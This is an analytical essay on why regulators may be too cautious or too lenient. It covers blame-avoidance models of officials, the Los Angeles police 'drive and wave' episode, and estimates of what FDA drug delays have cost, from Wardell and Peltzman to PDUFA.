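Officials who fear blame may also demand another trial. At a 10% risk, the public should wait for a conclusive trial only if the delay loses less than about 44% of the product's benefit. Officials who count harms four times over weigh a benefit of 22.5 against a harm of 40, so they see immediate approval as a loss of 17.5 and rule it out. They then compare the trial only with outright refusal, and prefer the trial even if the delay loses nearly all the benefit.

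The last three rows add back the blame for refusal. Only the ratio of *w* to *v* matters, so officials under heavy pressure from both sides can end up with the same threshold as the public. Some of the pressure to approve comes from review deadlines. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains that when the FDA misses a deadline, investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in, and the main harm to the agency is to its reputation. The AIDS protests added to this pressure. They made FDA officials realise that they were "protecting people to death", according to a speaker quoted in *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation*.

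Because the ratio differs from product to product, an agency can be too cautious about obscure drugs and too lenient with famous ones while its average record still looks about right.

### Why honest officials give in to complaints

The formula takes the weights as given. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, showed how similar weights could arise among officials who want to decide well. The model has a regulator, a company, and an audience whose respect the regulator wants, such as professional peers or future employers.

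In Leaver's main example, an electricity company has either low or high costs, and only the company knows which. The regulator can be tough, by opening a review to cut the company's prices, or generous, by leaving them alone. The right decision is to be tough if costs are low and generous if they are high. The regulator investigates the costs but may misjudge them. Able regulators are right more often than weak ones. Regulators know their own ability, but the audience has to guess it from their decisions.

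Before the regulator decides, the company makes it known that it will protest publicly if a tough decision turns out to be wrong. It will say nothing if a generous decision turns out to be wrong, because it profits from those. So the audience learns whether a tough decision was correct, but never whether a generous one was.

Suppose that half of all regulators are able and reach the right view 90% of the time, while the rest are weak and reach it 60% of the time. If all of them follow their own judgement, a generous decision tells the audience nothing, and it puts the chance that the regulator is able at 50%. After a tough decision that proves right, it raises that chance to 60%. After a tough decision that proves wrong, it lowers it to 20%. Weak regulators who are tough can thus expect an average rating of

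0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%,

which is worse than the 50% they get by being generous. For able regulators the average after a tough decision is 56%, so they gain by being tough.

In Leaver's solution, weak regulators sometimes follow their judgement and sometimes give in, making the generous decision regardless of it. If they always gave in, the audience would treat any tough decision as proof of ability, and weak regulators would be tempted to be tough to look able. They also get satisfaction from deciding correctly, so they give in only if they care enough about their reputation. In the example, being seen as certainly able rather than certainly weak has to be worth more than about 3.3 times the satisfaction of a correct decision.

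In this model, the company gets more generous decisions than the public interest justifies, even though nobody takes a bribe and no regulator wants the company to win. Leaver calls this "minimal squawk" behaviour because officials choose the decision that draws the least complaint.

The direction of the bias depends on which mistakes come to light. Leaver shows that regulators would be too tough if only their overly generous decisions were exposed, and that the bias disappears if the audience learns about every mistake or about none. The FDA's critics in effect describe a version of this model in which doctors discover harmful approvals but nobody discovers harmful refusals. Weak officials would then refuse applications to avoid being exposed. But if a company and a patient group are ready to contest a refusal, approval becomes the decision less likely to draw attention.

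Drug companies may be more reluctant to protest than the electricity company in the model. Carpenter and Ezell point out that even a profitable drug company depends on future approvals, so it has good reason to stay friendly with the regulator. A small company with a single product has less to lose, which may be why Replimune and Capricor fought their refusals openly.

### The test on electricity prices

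In the United States, state public utility commissions set the prices that electricity companies may charge, and commissioners serve fixed terms. Leaver reasoned that commissioners with long terms should worry less about their reputation, because they have more years to enjoy having decided well and longer to wait before they need another job. So they should be more willing to open a review when a company's costs are falling and its prices ought to come down. The rival theory, regulatory capture, holds that companies in effect buy friendly decisions. It predicts fewer reviews under long terms, because companies have more time to build a corrupt relationship.

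Leaver's 2007 working paper matched 99 electricity companies in 39 states with the commissions that regulated them from 1982 to 1990. Five states changed the length of commissioners' terms during that time, and their average term fell from 6.6 to 4.8 years. Pennsylvania cut its terms from ten years to five. Reviews became rarer everywhere, but the share of companies facing a new review in a given year fell further in the five states, from 64% to 5%, than in states that kept long terms, where it fell from 57% to about 25%. Because so few states changed their terms, this difference is only weakly significant.

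Leaver then analyzed data from all 39 states, controlling for other differences between them. Lengthening the term from five years to six raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points for companies whose costs had fallen most and zero for companies whose costs had risen most. Capture does not easily explain this pattern, which is what one would expect if commissioners with short terms were avoiding fights with companies.

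Customers seem to have paid higher prices as a result. Household prices were about 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour lower for each extra year in regulators' terms. Leaver put the saving at about $20 per household a year, but that assumes a household uses some 30,800 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times what a typical American home uses. A saving of $6 or $7 is more realistic.

The records often don't show whether the commission or the company asked for a review. Companies usually ask for reviews to raise prices, so the lower prices under long terms suggest that commissions asked for the extra reviews. Commissioners who serve longer may also get better at running reviews, which could explain the increase. Leaver's best evidence against this explanation comes from states that shortened their terms between 1976 and 1988. The number of reviews there fell immediately, when commissioners had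 less time left in office but had not yet lost any experience. Leaver accepts that tracking individual commissioners through their careers would be a cleaner test.

The study also did not measure complaints. It shows that commissioners with shorter terms were softer on companies, and fear of criticism is a plausible explanation. But if that is the reason, avoiding blame made these regulators lenient. The companies had a lot of money at stake and knew their own costs, while each customer was losing a few dollars a year without knowing it.

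### When complaints suddenly count for more

The Los Angeles police provide a more direct test, because their department changed how much a complaint could hurt an officer and later changed it back. Prendergast (2021) studied both changes in *Drive and Wave*. In 1998, after a scandal over crimes committed by an anti-gang squad, the department began to investigate every complaint from the public. Complaints tripled between 1997 and 2000, and far more officers were suspended or lost their jobs.

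By 2002 the number of arrests per reported crime had fallen by 40%. Officers called their new habit "drive and wave". In November 2002, because of a backlog, the department let commanders dismiss complaints they considered frivolous, but did not publicise the change. By 2006 arrests per crime had returned to their 1998 level. Arrests per crime barely changed throughout at the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which has some stations surrounded by areas the city police patrol.

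Prendergast attributes much of the response to an imbalance in who could complain. An officer who made an arrest risked a complaint from the suspect, while an officer who drove past usually risked nothing. Chicago Booth's *From 2005* (2005) makes the general point that people who benefit from an official's mistake don't report it, so a guilty suspect will never complain about not being arrested. Drug offences often have no victim to notice that the police did nothing, and drug arrests fell by 44% between 1998 and 2001, slightly more than arrests overall.

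The public was probably no worse off without some of the lost arrests, because officers may have been avoiding encounters in which they would have used unlawful force. Use of force per crime rose by 35% after the department relaxed its rules. But homicides in the city rose by 49% between 1998 and 2002 and fell by 30% over the next three years, with no similar swing in the sheriff's areas. Prendergast cautions that homicide trends in the two areas had differed before 1998.

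In Prendergast's model, investigators sometimes mistake proper police work for misconduct. If they never did, an honest officer would have nothing to fear from making an arrest. Approval officials have a similar problem. Someone who correctly approves ten products, each with a 10% risk of harm, should expect one of them to cause harm, and a congressional committee may not be able to tell bad luck from bad judgement.

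The Los Angeles police responded to blame by doing less. For an approval body, doing less means leaving products off the market, so this evidence gives some support to the FDA's critics. For a threshold body that mostly hears complaints from AI developers, doing less would mean letting the developers continue.

### Waiting without fear

A regulator may also approve slowly for a more defensible reason, to learn more about a drug's risks. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) models approval as a decision about when to stop learning. The regulator revises its estimate of a drug's danger as trial results arrive, and it can approve at any time. Approving too early could damage its reputation for protecting the public, while waiting annoys patients and the company.

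Each new result is worth less than the one before. If *s* measures the regulator's uncertainty about the drug at the start and *n* measures how much chance affects the trial results, the uncertainty remaining after time *t* is

1 / (1/*s* + *t*/*n*).

With *s* and *n* both set at 1, uncertainty falls from 1 to 1/2 in the first period, then to 1/3, then to 1/4. Early in the review, the regulator still has a lot to learn, so it approves only if the drug looks much safer than it needs to be. It relaxes this requirement as evidence builds, and approves once the estimated danger drops below the current limit.

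The regulator in Carpenter's model is not averse to uncertainty in itself, and it makes the best decision it can given its aims. Yet it never approves a drug immediately, and it leaves some waiting forever without formally rejecting them. An outsider who saw only the delays could easily, and wrongly, conclude that the agency was too afraid to decide.

Political pressure works through the reward for approval, which is larger when a disease affects more people, when its patients have more allies willing to lobby for them, and when fewer treatments exist. A larger reward shortens the wait. Companies that apply often also get quicker decisions, because the regulator already knows a lot about them. This can hold even for a company with a somewhat worse safety record than average, so a new company may wait longer for approval of an equally good drug. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*,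 Carpenter and Ting likewise found that the kind of error depends on the applicant's size. Their model predicts that when testing is short, wrongful refusals fall mainly on small firms and wrongful approvals are more likely for large ones, and that the reverse is true when testing is long.

Some of the delay in Carpenter's model is justified because the public also benefits from better information. The part that may be over-caution comes from the assumption that a lost reputation is very hard to rebuild. Carpenter supposes that withdrawing a harmful drug does nothing to restore the agency's standing, since everyone can already see that it made a mistake. But a withdrawal protects patients. Suppose a product would do 100 units of harm if it stayed on the market, but the agency could withdraw it after only 10. With *B* still at 25, the public's threshold rises from 20% to 25 / (25 + 10), or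 about 71%. An agency that expects to lose the same amount of reputation whether or not it withdraws the product would keep its threshold at 20%.

The FDA's record fits some of these predictions. *Arbiter of science* (2012), a study of 839 drugs approved between 1990 and 2004, found that companies with higher scientific standing got faster approval. Their advantage grew after a major drug withdrawal, when one would expect officials to worry most about the agency's reputation. But a company's standing in unrelated areas of medicine mattered more than its standing in the drug's own area, which would be odd if officials used standing only to judge how good the drug was. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that FDA decisions also bunch up just before review deadlines, as one would expect if officials value extra time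 but dislike criticism for lateness.

Other delays have nothing to do with reputation. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews got 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the FDA added. A slow review may therefore reflect a shortage of reviewers rather than fear.

An agency might even decide slowly to guard against leniency. Prendergast (2003) argued in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* that officials overseen through complaints are tempted to give people whatever they ask for. An agency can sensibly respond by ignoring some justified complaints and taking longer over decisions than would otherwise be ideal.

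### What independence changes

Independent bodies often combine secure jobs with a narrow mandate, and the two can push the threshold in opposite directions.

Job security reduces the weight officials give to criticism. In Leaver's model, this weight depends on the length of the term and how much officials discount the future. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the weight on reputation is about 3.6 under a four-year term, 2.9 under a five-year term and 1.4 under a ten-year term. If a correct decision is worth 1 on the same scale, the weak regulators in the earlier example are sometimes too generous once the weight passes about 3.3, which happens under a four-year term but not a five-year one. The exact cut-off means little because it depends on made-up abilities, but the example shows how a modest change in tenure could matter.

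The same reasoning applies to over-caution. Suppose the officials with a threshold of 6% count harm once for the public's sake and three more times out of fear. If secure jobs halved the fear, their total weight on harm would fall from 4 to 2.5 and their threshold would rise to about 9%, still well below the public's 20%.

Tenure can only help so much, because the audience in Leaver's model includes professional peers, whose opinion matters to officials even when nobody can dismiss them. This may explain why job security did not reassure Henry Miller's colleagues at the FDA. Leaver is wary of appointing mid-career professionals such as academics to short terms, because they care a great deal about their peers and their next job, and suggests that older career civil servants may sometimes be a better choice. But the working paper does not recommend jobs for life, because its data can't rule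 out that companies would find it worthwhile to corrupt officials who stayed long enough.

A narrow mandate affects the benefit side of the formula. Officials whose job is only to prevent harm have little reason to count a product's benefits in full, particularly as the profits go to the company and the health gains to patients. If the officials with secure jobs and a 9% threshold counted only half of the benefits, their threshold would drop to just under 5%, lower than before they got job security. Officials who gave benefits no weight would refuse anything that carried any risk.

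Leaver's data are not evidence about this effect, because they cover the length of commissioners' terms and not what commissioners were legally required to consider. The data also do not show how much term length would change decisions in which a mistake can kill people.

Distance from industry has no fixed effect either. It should make a body stricter where companies do most of the complaining, as they did over electricity prices. This is an improvement if the body was too lenient, but if it was already too cautious, distance reduces the influence of some of the few people with a reason to object.

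A bias towards caution can still be deliberate and sensible. Prendergast argued in *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* that agencies tend to hire officials who are biased against the people they deal with, to make up for the weaknesses of oversight through complaints. If pressure from companies makes officials count lost benefits twice, hiring people who count harms twice brings the threshold back to 20%. But if lawmakers then shield those officials from the companies, the threshold falls to 11%, because the bias remains without the pressure it was meant to offset.

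## What has delay in drug approval cost?

Critics of the FDA have been trying since the 1970s to estimate how many people died because the agency delayed drugs. Most of their estimates multiply three numbers: the lives a drug would save in a year if every suitable patient took it, the share of those patients who would have taken it, and the number of years the agency delayed it. Trials have often established the first number fairly well by the time the estimate is made. The other two are harder to determine, especially the length of the delay, because a drug can reach patients late for reasons unrelated to the agency.

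### Britain and the United States after 1962

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the new drugs that reached the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971. British doctors worked to standards similar to those of American doctors, but their government demanded less of drug companies. In 1963, Britain began to review the safety of new drugs before they were sold, but it did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971.

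*Deadly Overcaution*, an essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares when drugs reached Britain and the United States. Among drugs sold in both countries, those introduced between 1962 and 1965 reached the United States an average of six months before Britain, but those introduced between 1966 and 1971 reached it an average of 15 months after. Another 98 drugs went on sale in only one of the two countries, 77 of them in Britain.

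A longer list of drugs does not guarantee better medicine, so Wardell also reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and surveyed doctors. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that British doctors considered the drugs important, while American doctors were mostly unaware of them. Wardell concluded that extra side effects had done little harm in Britain and that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution.

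In 1973 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau told a Senate hearing that he knew of no important foreign drug "known to be safe and effective" for which Americans lacked an alternative. Seidman considers this nearly a tautology, because the FDA would call a drug safe and effective only if it had enough evidence to approve it. By 1974 the bureau had a new director, Richard Crout, who conceded that some of the drugs unavailable in the United States offered modest gains. He called any lag in important drugs an inevitable result of the standards set by law.

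The law cannot have been the only cause. The FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and several of its staff told Seidman that one official had been able to block them. This official distrusted everything the companies said and thought the market already had enough drugs. The agency's managers began removing such bottlenecks in 1970, and in 1974 Wardell told Congress that the FDA had improved markedly, although the law had not changed.

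Wardell's comparison is good evidence that drugs arrived late, but it cannot show why. Some companies may have launched in their home countries first. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas note in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that the FDA had historically refused to accept foreign trials as proof, so other companies had to repeat their research. The FDA was responsible for the repeated trials, but not for where companies chose to launch first.

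The gap was still there in the 1980s. Of the 204 new drugs introduced in the United States from 1977 to 1987, 114 were already on sale in Britain, where they had arrived more than five years earlier on average. Only 41 of Britain's 186 new drugs had reached the United States first, by an average of two and a half years. The two countries withdrew nearly the same number of drugs for safety reasons, so the extra delay does not seem to have given Americans much protection.

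### Peltzman's estimate

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to work out whether the 1962 law had left patients better or worse off overall. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, Peltzman assumed that companies want more drugs on the market when they expect doctors to write more prescriptions, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number already on the market. This model fitted the figures for 1948 to 1962 well. For later years, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the entire difference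 to the law.

He then put a value on the missing drugs using consumer surplus, which is the amount buyers would have been willing to pay for something beyond its actual price. With a straight-line demand curve, the surplus from one year's new drugs is

½ × (highest price anyone would pay − actual price) × market share × size of the market.

Peltzman measured both prices relative to those of older drugs. The market here covers only the types of medicine in which new drugs appeared, at 1970 values:

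- Before the law: ½ × (1.872 − 1.199) × 12.6% × $1,222 million ≈ $52 million a year
- After the law: ½ × (1.390 − 1.094) × 5.5% × $1,201 million ≈ $10 million a year

Patients therefore seemed to lose $42 million a year on each year's new drugs. The loss would continue for as long as those drugs would have been useful. At a discount rate of 10%, losing $42 million a year forever is equivalent to losing $420 million today.

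This would overstate the loss if doctors had been prescribing useless drugs because of false claims, which the law was meant to stop. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would abandon such drugs after trying them. But new drugs from before 1962 held almost the same share of the market four years after launch as after one. He concluded that wasted spending had been trivial, and put the final loss at $330 to $400 million for each year the law was in force. After adding a smaller loss from weaker price competition, he likened the law's net effect to a 5 to 10% tax on all prescriptions.

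The weakest step is treating steady sales as proof that a drug works. Many patients recover or feel better whatever they take, so a doctor who treats a few dozen cannot easily tell whether the drug helped. Peltzman did check the sales figures against expert evaluations by the American Medical Association, which judged 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 to be of doubtful value or worse value than an alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. Even on pessimistic assumptions, avoiding such drugs saved patients at most $139 million, well short of the estimated loss.

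But these figures cover only new chemical entities. Most other new products were combinations of existing drugs, which the association criticised heavily, and Peltzman did not rule out that the law had helped patients in this category. By 1984, an official review of drugs approved before the law had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, so ineffective drugs were a bigger problem than his estimate suggests.

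Peltzman expected hospitals to avoid useless new drugs, because they often had expert committees to choose their drugs. A year after launch, new drugs from before 1962 had 14% of sales outside hospitals and under 6% inside, but three years later hospitals had nearly caught up. Peltzman suggested that large institutions might have been wary because a single mistake would affect many patients and attract publicity, though he thought the committees might simply have been slow.

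The article also leaves out safety, which Peltzman covered in a longer study. He concluded, tentatively, that the law had so far neither made drugs significantly safer nor delayed any extraordinary advance. Disasters on the scale of thalidomide are so rare that eight years of data could hardly have shown whether the law prevented one.

### How much of the decline was the law's doing?

The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress passed the law. The later drop to about 16 a year is 40% when measured from 27, but 61% when measured from the average for 1951 to 1962. Peltzman's model accounts for the earlier fall and predicts a recovery that did not happen, but it is based on only 15 years of data.

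It also ignores everything that might have made drugs harder to develop. Scientists may have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. Thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more careful whatever the law said, and better laboratory methods gave companies more tests to run. All of these would have affected Britain too, so Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a control. They calculated how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced for every million dollars it had spent on research some five years earlier:

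| Period | United States | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s, research productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. It then fell faster in Britain than in the United States, just as Britain introduced its own requirement to prove that drugs worked.

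Grabowski and colleagues next assumed that American productivity would have declined at the British rate if the law had not changed, and they attributed the additional American decline to the law. In their main calculation, the law multiplied the cost of each new drug by about 2.3. Other versions gave factors as low as 1.8. Regulation therefore accounted for somewhat more than a third of the rise in costs.

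This suggests that Peltzman's estimate is too high. If companies had spent the same on research but the cost of each drug had been lower by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, they would have introduced 29 to 37 new drugs a year. The law would then have reduced the number of new drugs by 13 to 21 a year, compared with Peltzman's estimate of 25. The range is rough because the British figures include only two years before 1962. It may also be too low, because British companies that wanted to sell in the United States had to meet the new American rules too. Even so, the loss is substantial, and the international comparison makes it hard to attribute to a worldwide slump in discovery.

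### Beta-blockers and the 100,000 deaths

The most frequently cited deaths attributed to delayed drug approval involve beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure. According to *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims* (Williams, 2018), Europeans widely used them in the mid-1970s to prevent second heart attacks, while the FDA held up approvals because of cancers in animals. When the agency approved one for this use in 1981, it said the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year. Williams concludes that as many as 100,000 people died waiting.

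Dividing 100,000 by 17,000 gives a delay of about six years, so the claim holds only if the FDA should have acted in 1975. Trials from around that time suggested that beta-blockers prevented deaths, but a trial of propranolol published in 1980 found no benefit. The most convincing evidence came from a Norwegian trial of timolol in 1,884 people who had survived a heart attack, published in April 1981. There were 152 deaths among patients on a placebo and 98 among those on timolol. The FDA approved timolol for such patients later that year, so an official who waited for this trial delayed the drug by less than nine months after its publication.

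The claim also assumes that every suitable patient would have taken the drug. Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reported in 1997 that only 21% of eligible elderly patients in New Jersey received a beta-blocker after a heart attack between 1987 and 1992, years after the approval. The total changes enormously with these two inputs:

| Lives saved per year at full use | Share of patients treated | Delay | Deaths from delay |
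| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17,000 | 100% | 6 years | 102,000 |
| 17,000 | 21% | 6 years | About 21,400 |
| 17,000 | 100% | 9 months | 12,750 |
| 17,000 | 21% | 9 months | About 2,700 |

American doctors also had beta-blockers all along. Propranolol had been on sale since the late 1960s, and atenolol and timolol were the fourth and fifth beta-blockers the FDA approved for high blood pressure, according to Koch-Weser. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, so they could have given propranolol to heart attack survivors. But its maker could not advertise that use, and some patients with asthma or heart failure could not tolerate it.

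Wardell separately estimated in 1978 that practolol, another beta-blocker, could be saving 10,000 American lives a year. Peltzman had named the same drug at the 1973 Senate hearing when senators challenged him to say what Americans were missing. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and cause dangerous scarring in the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in 1975. *Testing times* (Abraham and Davis, 2006) describes it as the first British drug disaster since the reforms that followed thalidomide. Wardell argued that doctors could by then keep the side effects trivial compared with the lives saved. He may have been right, but doctors knew which side effects to look for only because British patients had already suffered them.

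The FDA's commissioner, Donald Kennedy, defended the delay by arguing that many patients would take beta-blockers for years and that some of the drugs appeared capable of causing tumours. Wardell replied that the agency had avoided a suspected risk by accepting a much larger known one, and that companies had wasted about seven years re-examining old questions. Wardell had the stronger argument on the evidence available by the late 1970s. The delay probably caused deaths, plausibly thousands and perhaps tens of thousands, but the total reaches 100,000 only if every input is set to its most extreme value.

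The Competitive Enterprise Institute applied similar arithmetic to misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers caused by painkillers. These ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year, and the drug appeared to prevent 94% of the ulcers. The FDA took nine and a half months to review it, and the institute estimated that 8,000 to 15,000 people might have lived if the drug had been available during that time. In a larger trial published in 1995, misoprostol reduced serious complications by only about 40%. Using that figure would lower the estimate to between 3,200 and 6,300, which still assumes that every patient at risk took the drug.

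The institute has a good answer to the objection that few patients take a drug in its first months. A nine-month delay also postpones every later stage of the drug's spread by nine months, so the relevant number is how many patients eventually use it. But the calculation treats the whole review as avoidable. By this method, an agency could avoid blame only by approving every good drug on the day the application arrived, which would leave no time for review.

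### Nine days in December 2020

Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine on December 2, 2020, and the FDA followed on December 11. Roughly 3,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid that winter, but multiplying that by the nine-day delay to get 27,000 deaths overstates the harm, because the vaccine could not have protected the whole country at once. There were few doses, and people had little protection until about two weeks after the first one.

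A better estimate starts with the people who could have had the vaccine earlier. By the end of December, about 3 million Americans had received a first dose of this vaccine or Moderna's. At 3,000 deaths a day in a population of 330 million, the average American's risk of dying was about 1 in 110,000 per day. If all 3 million had received their dose nine days sooner, and each had gained nine more days of complete protection, the earlier doses would have prevented about 245 deaths. If these people faced 20 times the average risk, as many frail nursing home residents did, the figure would be about 4,900.

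The harm from delay also depends on what was limiting vaccination. If factories were the bottleneck, earlier authorisation would only have released the doses already in storage, and later doses would have reached patients no sooner than they did. If clinics were the bottleneck, everyone in the queue would have been vaccinated earlier. The government had distributed more than 12 million doses by the end of December, so at first the clinics were slower than the factories. The head start would therefore have lasted into January and shrunk once supply became the limit, so the total harm would be higher than the calculation for December alone. The first vaccinations outside trials took place only six days apart, on December 8 in Britain and December 14 in the United States.

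Some of the wait fell outside those nine days. Pfizer announced on November 9 that the vaccine worked, but applied to the FDA only on November 20, because the agency wanted at least two months of safety data on half the participants. Even so, the FDA was only days slower than Britain and moved far faster than it usually does. *Peltzman Revisited*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, concludes that accelerated vaccine approval had unprecedented net benefits because it improved both health and the wider economy.

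### Trillions of dollars and millions of deaths

Recent estimates are far larger, mostly because they count the years of trials as well as the FDA's review. The economist Tomas Philipson has produced several. *Cost of Caution* (Sun and Philipson, 2010) calculated the value of the extra life patients would have gained from getting three successful treatments a year earlier. It came to $19 billion for a combination of HIV drugs, $8 billion for the breast cancer drug Herceptin and $310 million for Rituxan, which treats a cancer of the lymph system.

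Sun and Philipson acknowledge that they chose these treatments because they were successes. The figures therefore show how much is lost when a very good drug is late, but not what would happen if the FDA released drugs a year earlier in general. Nobody knows in advance which drugs will succeed, and most that enter Phase 3 trials fail, so most of the drugs patients could buy a year before the trials ended would later fail.

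Philipson's 2026 estimate has the same problem on a larger scale. Unleash Prosperity's *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases* quotes him as saying that developing "FDA-approved medical products" one to six years faster would be worth $10 trillion to $49 trillion. This estimate again covers products that passed. Faster and less thorough trials would also let through some products that do not work, and that loss should be subtracted from the gain.

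The lower figure, for a single year, is about a third of annual US economic output and some 370 times the combined value of getting the three treatments in the 2010 study a year earlier. The new estimate should be larger, because it covers medical devices as well as drugs and includes the effect of stronger incentives to innovate. But a total that big depends heavily on the assumed number and value of future products.

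Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* reported that the gain would come from cutting a year from the FDA's "drug review process". Since the review normally takes less than a year, most of that year would have to come from the trials. Philipson says that most of the roughly ten years of development is spent showing that a drug works rather than that it is safe, but the same trials also detect the rarer side effects.

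An even higher estimate, published online, attributes 102 million deaths between 1962 and 2024 to the requirement to prove effectiveness. That is about 1.6 million a year, more than half of all deaths in the United States, so it must be a worldwide total. The estimate therefore counts deaths in other countries as effects of an American rule, although those countries have their own regulators and many patients there could not have afforded the drugs.

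The estimate also assumes that patients could have had each drug 8.2 years earlier, as soon as early trials had established that it was safe. Phase 1 trials are too small to establish safety, and only about one in ten or twelve of the drugs that pass them gets through the next two phases. Researchers would still have had to find out which drugs worked, and patients would have been taking the others in the meantime.

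### Testing that would have happened anyway

The hardest part of any estimate is subtracting the testing that companies would have done without the FDA. Companies have their own reasons to test, because a dangerous drug brings lawsuits and damages the reputation of their other products. An executive at the drug maker Eli Lilly argued in the 1970s that companies would have adopted many of the new safety tests even if no regulator had asked for them.

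Paperwork from another company, Parke-Davis, supports this up to a point. Seidman reports that the company submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 for one in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. These were different kinds of drug, but the files were clearly growing long before the 1962 law could have affected them, and they also grew a great deal after it.

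Insurers and public programmes also want evidence before they pay for a drug. By 1971 California and Illinois had expert committees to decide which medicines their public assistance programmes would cover. Fifty years later, Medicare restricted payment for aducanumab even though the FDA had approved it. If the FDA stopped requiring proof that drugs work, insurers would probably ask for some themselves, but they might accept smaller trials. Patients willing to pay could also buy the drug while insurers waited for evidence.

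Peltzman thought the 1962 law had delayed new drugs by at least two years. For the period he studied, that is a more reasonable starting point than the full length of drug development. If an estimate counts eight years of delay when the agency caused only two, its death toll will be four times too high even if its other inputs are correct.

Delays in the review itself are easier to attribute. The average review took seven months in 1962 and thirty in 1967, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, and still took more than thirty at the end of the 1980s. The FDA needs some of that time to check the evidence, but nobody benefits from the months an application spends waiting for a reviewer. Either the agency or Congress, which sets its budget, is responsible for that wait.

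### The lag today

The lag behind Europe that Wardell described has since reversed. FDA reviews became much faster after 1992, when PDUFA introduced company fees and deadlines. A 2012 study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared approvals from 2001 to 2010. The FDA took a median of 303 days to complete its first review of a new drug, compared with 352 in Canada and 366 at the European Medicines Agency. Of the drugs that both the United States and Europe approved, 64% reached the American market first. A follow-up covering 2011 to 2015 found a median total review time of 306 days at the FDA and 383 at the European agency. These figures end in 2015, so they cannot show whether the FDA's upheavals of 2025 and 2026 slowed its reviews.

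European patients often wait even longer, because national health systems negotiate a price after a drug is approved. A reasonably quick regulator does not guarantee access either. In 2023 Japan's health ministry counted 143 drugs that were approved in the United States or Europe but not in Japan, and companies had not begun to develop 86 of them for the Japanese market.

The FDA's current lead over other regulators weakens the old criticism that Americans wait for drugs that patients in other countries already have, but Americans may still wait too long. Companies usually run one set of large trials and submit the results to all the major regulators. If those trials take longer than they should, patients everywhere get the drug late, and a comparison between countries doesn't show the delay.

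## What happened when drug reviews were made faster?

In the late 1980s, the FDA took well over two years on average to review a drug, and nobody knew how much of that time the reviewers needed. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) came close to testing this by funding more reviewers and setting deadlines for their work. If the old reviews had been needlessly slow, faster ones should have brought patients useful drugs sooner without letting through many more harmful ones.

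### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Under PDUFA, a company pays a fee with each application and annual fees for its factories and products. The fee for an application with clinical data rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $573,500 in 2004 (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*). By 2008, fees covered about half of what the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. The FDA's main drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

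In return, the FDA promised to act on 90% of applications by a deadline. According to *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007), reviewers had six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatment, and 12 months for the rest. Congress later cut the 12 months to 10. The agency could meet a deadline by sending the company a list of deficiencies, so a drug reviewed on time could still take years to win approval. The law expires every five years, and the FDA risked losing the fees if it missed its targets.

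Approval times fell sharply:

| Period | Average time to approval | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1979–86 | 33.6 months | 27.1 months |
| 1987–92 | 28.2 months | 23.8 months |
| First five years of PDUFA | 18.6 months | 16.2 months |
| Second five years of PDUFA | 16.1 months | 12.3 months |

Part of the decline in approval times would have happened anyway. In an analysis of 662 drugs, Philipson and colleagues found that approval times were already falling by nearly 2% a year before PDUFA. The decline sped up to 9 or 10% a year in the law's first five years and about 5% a year in the next five. The new reviewers and the deadlines arrived together, so these figures don't show how much each contributed, but the known link between staff numbers and review times suggests that the extra reviewers account for part of the change.

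### What was the time worth?

Philipson and colleagues estimated when each drug would have reached the market without PDUFA, then calculated what its earlier arrival was worth. They extended sales figures for 284 drugs into a 15-year sales curve for each drug while it was under patent, followed by another 15 years of declining value after the patent expired. They assumed that without PDUFA the same curve would have started later. They measured a drug's value as companies' revenue minus production costs and fees, plus estimated consumer surplus.

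At a discount rate of 3% a year, sales under patent were worth about 1.3% more with PDUFA than without it, as one would expect if the law had brought the average dollar of sales forward by about five months. Companies gained about $11 billion, and companies and patients together gained $18 billion to $31 billion. The published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), lowered the bottom of the combined range to $14 billion.

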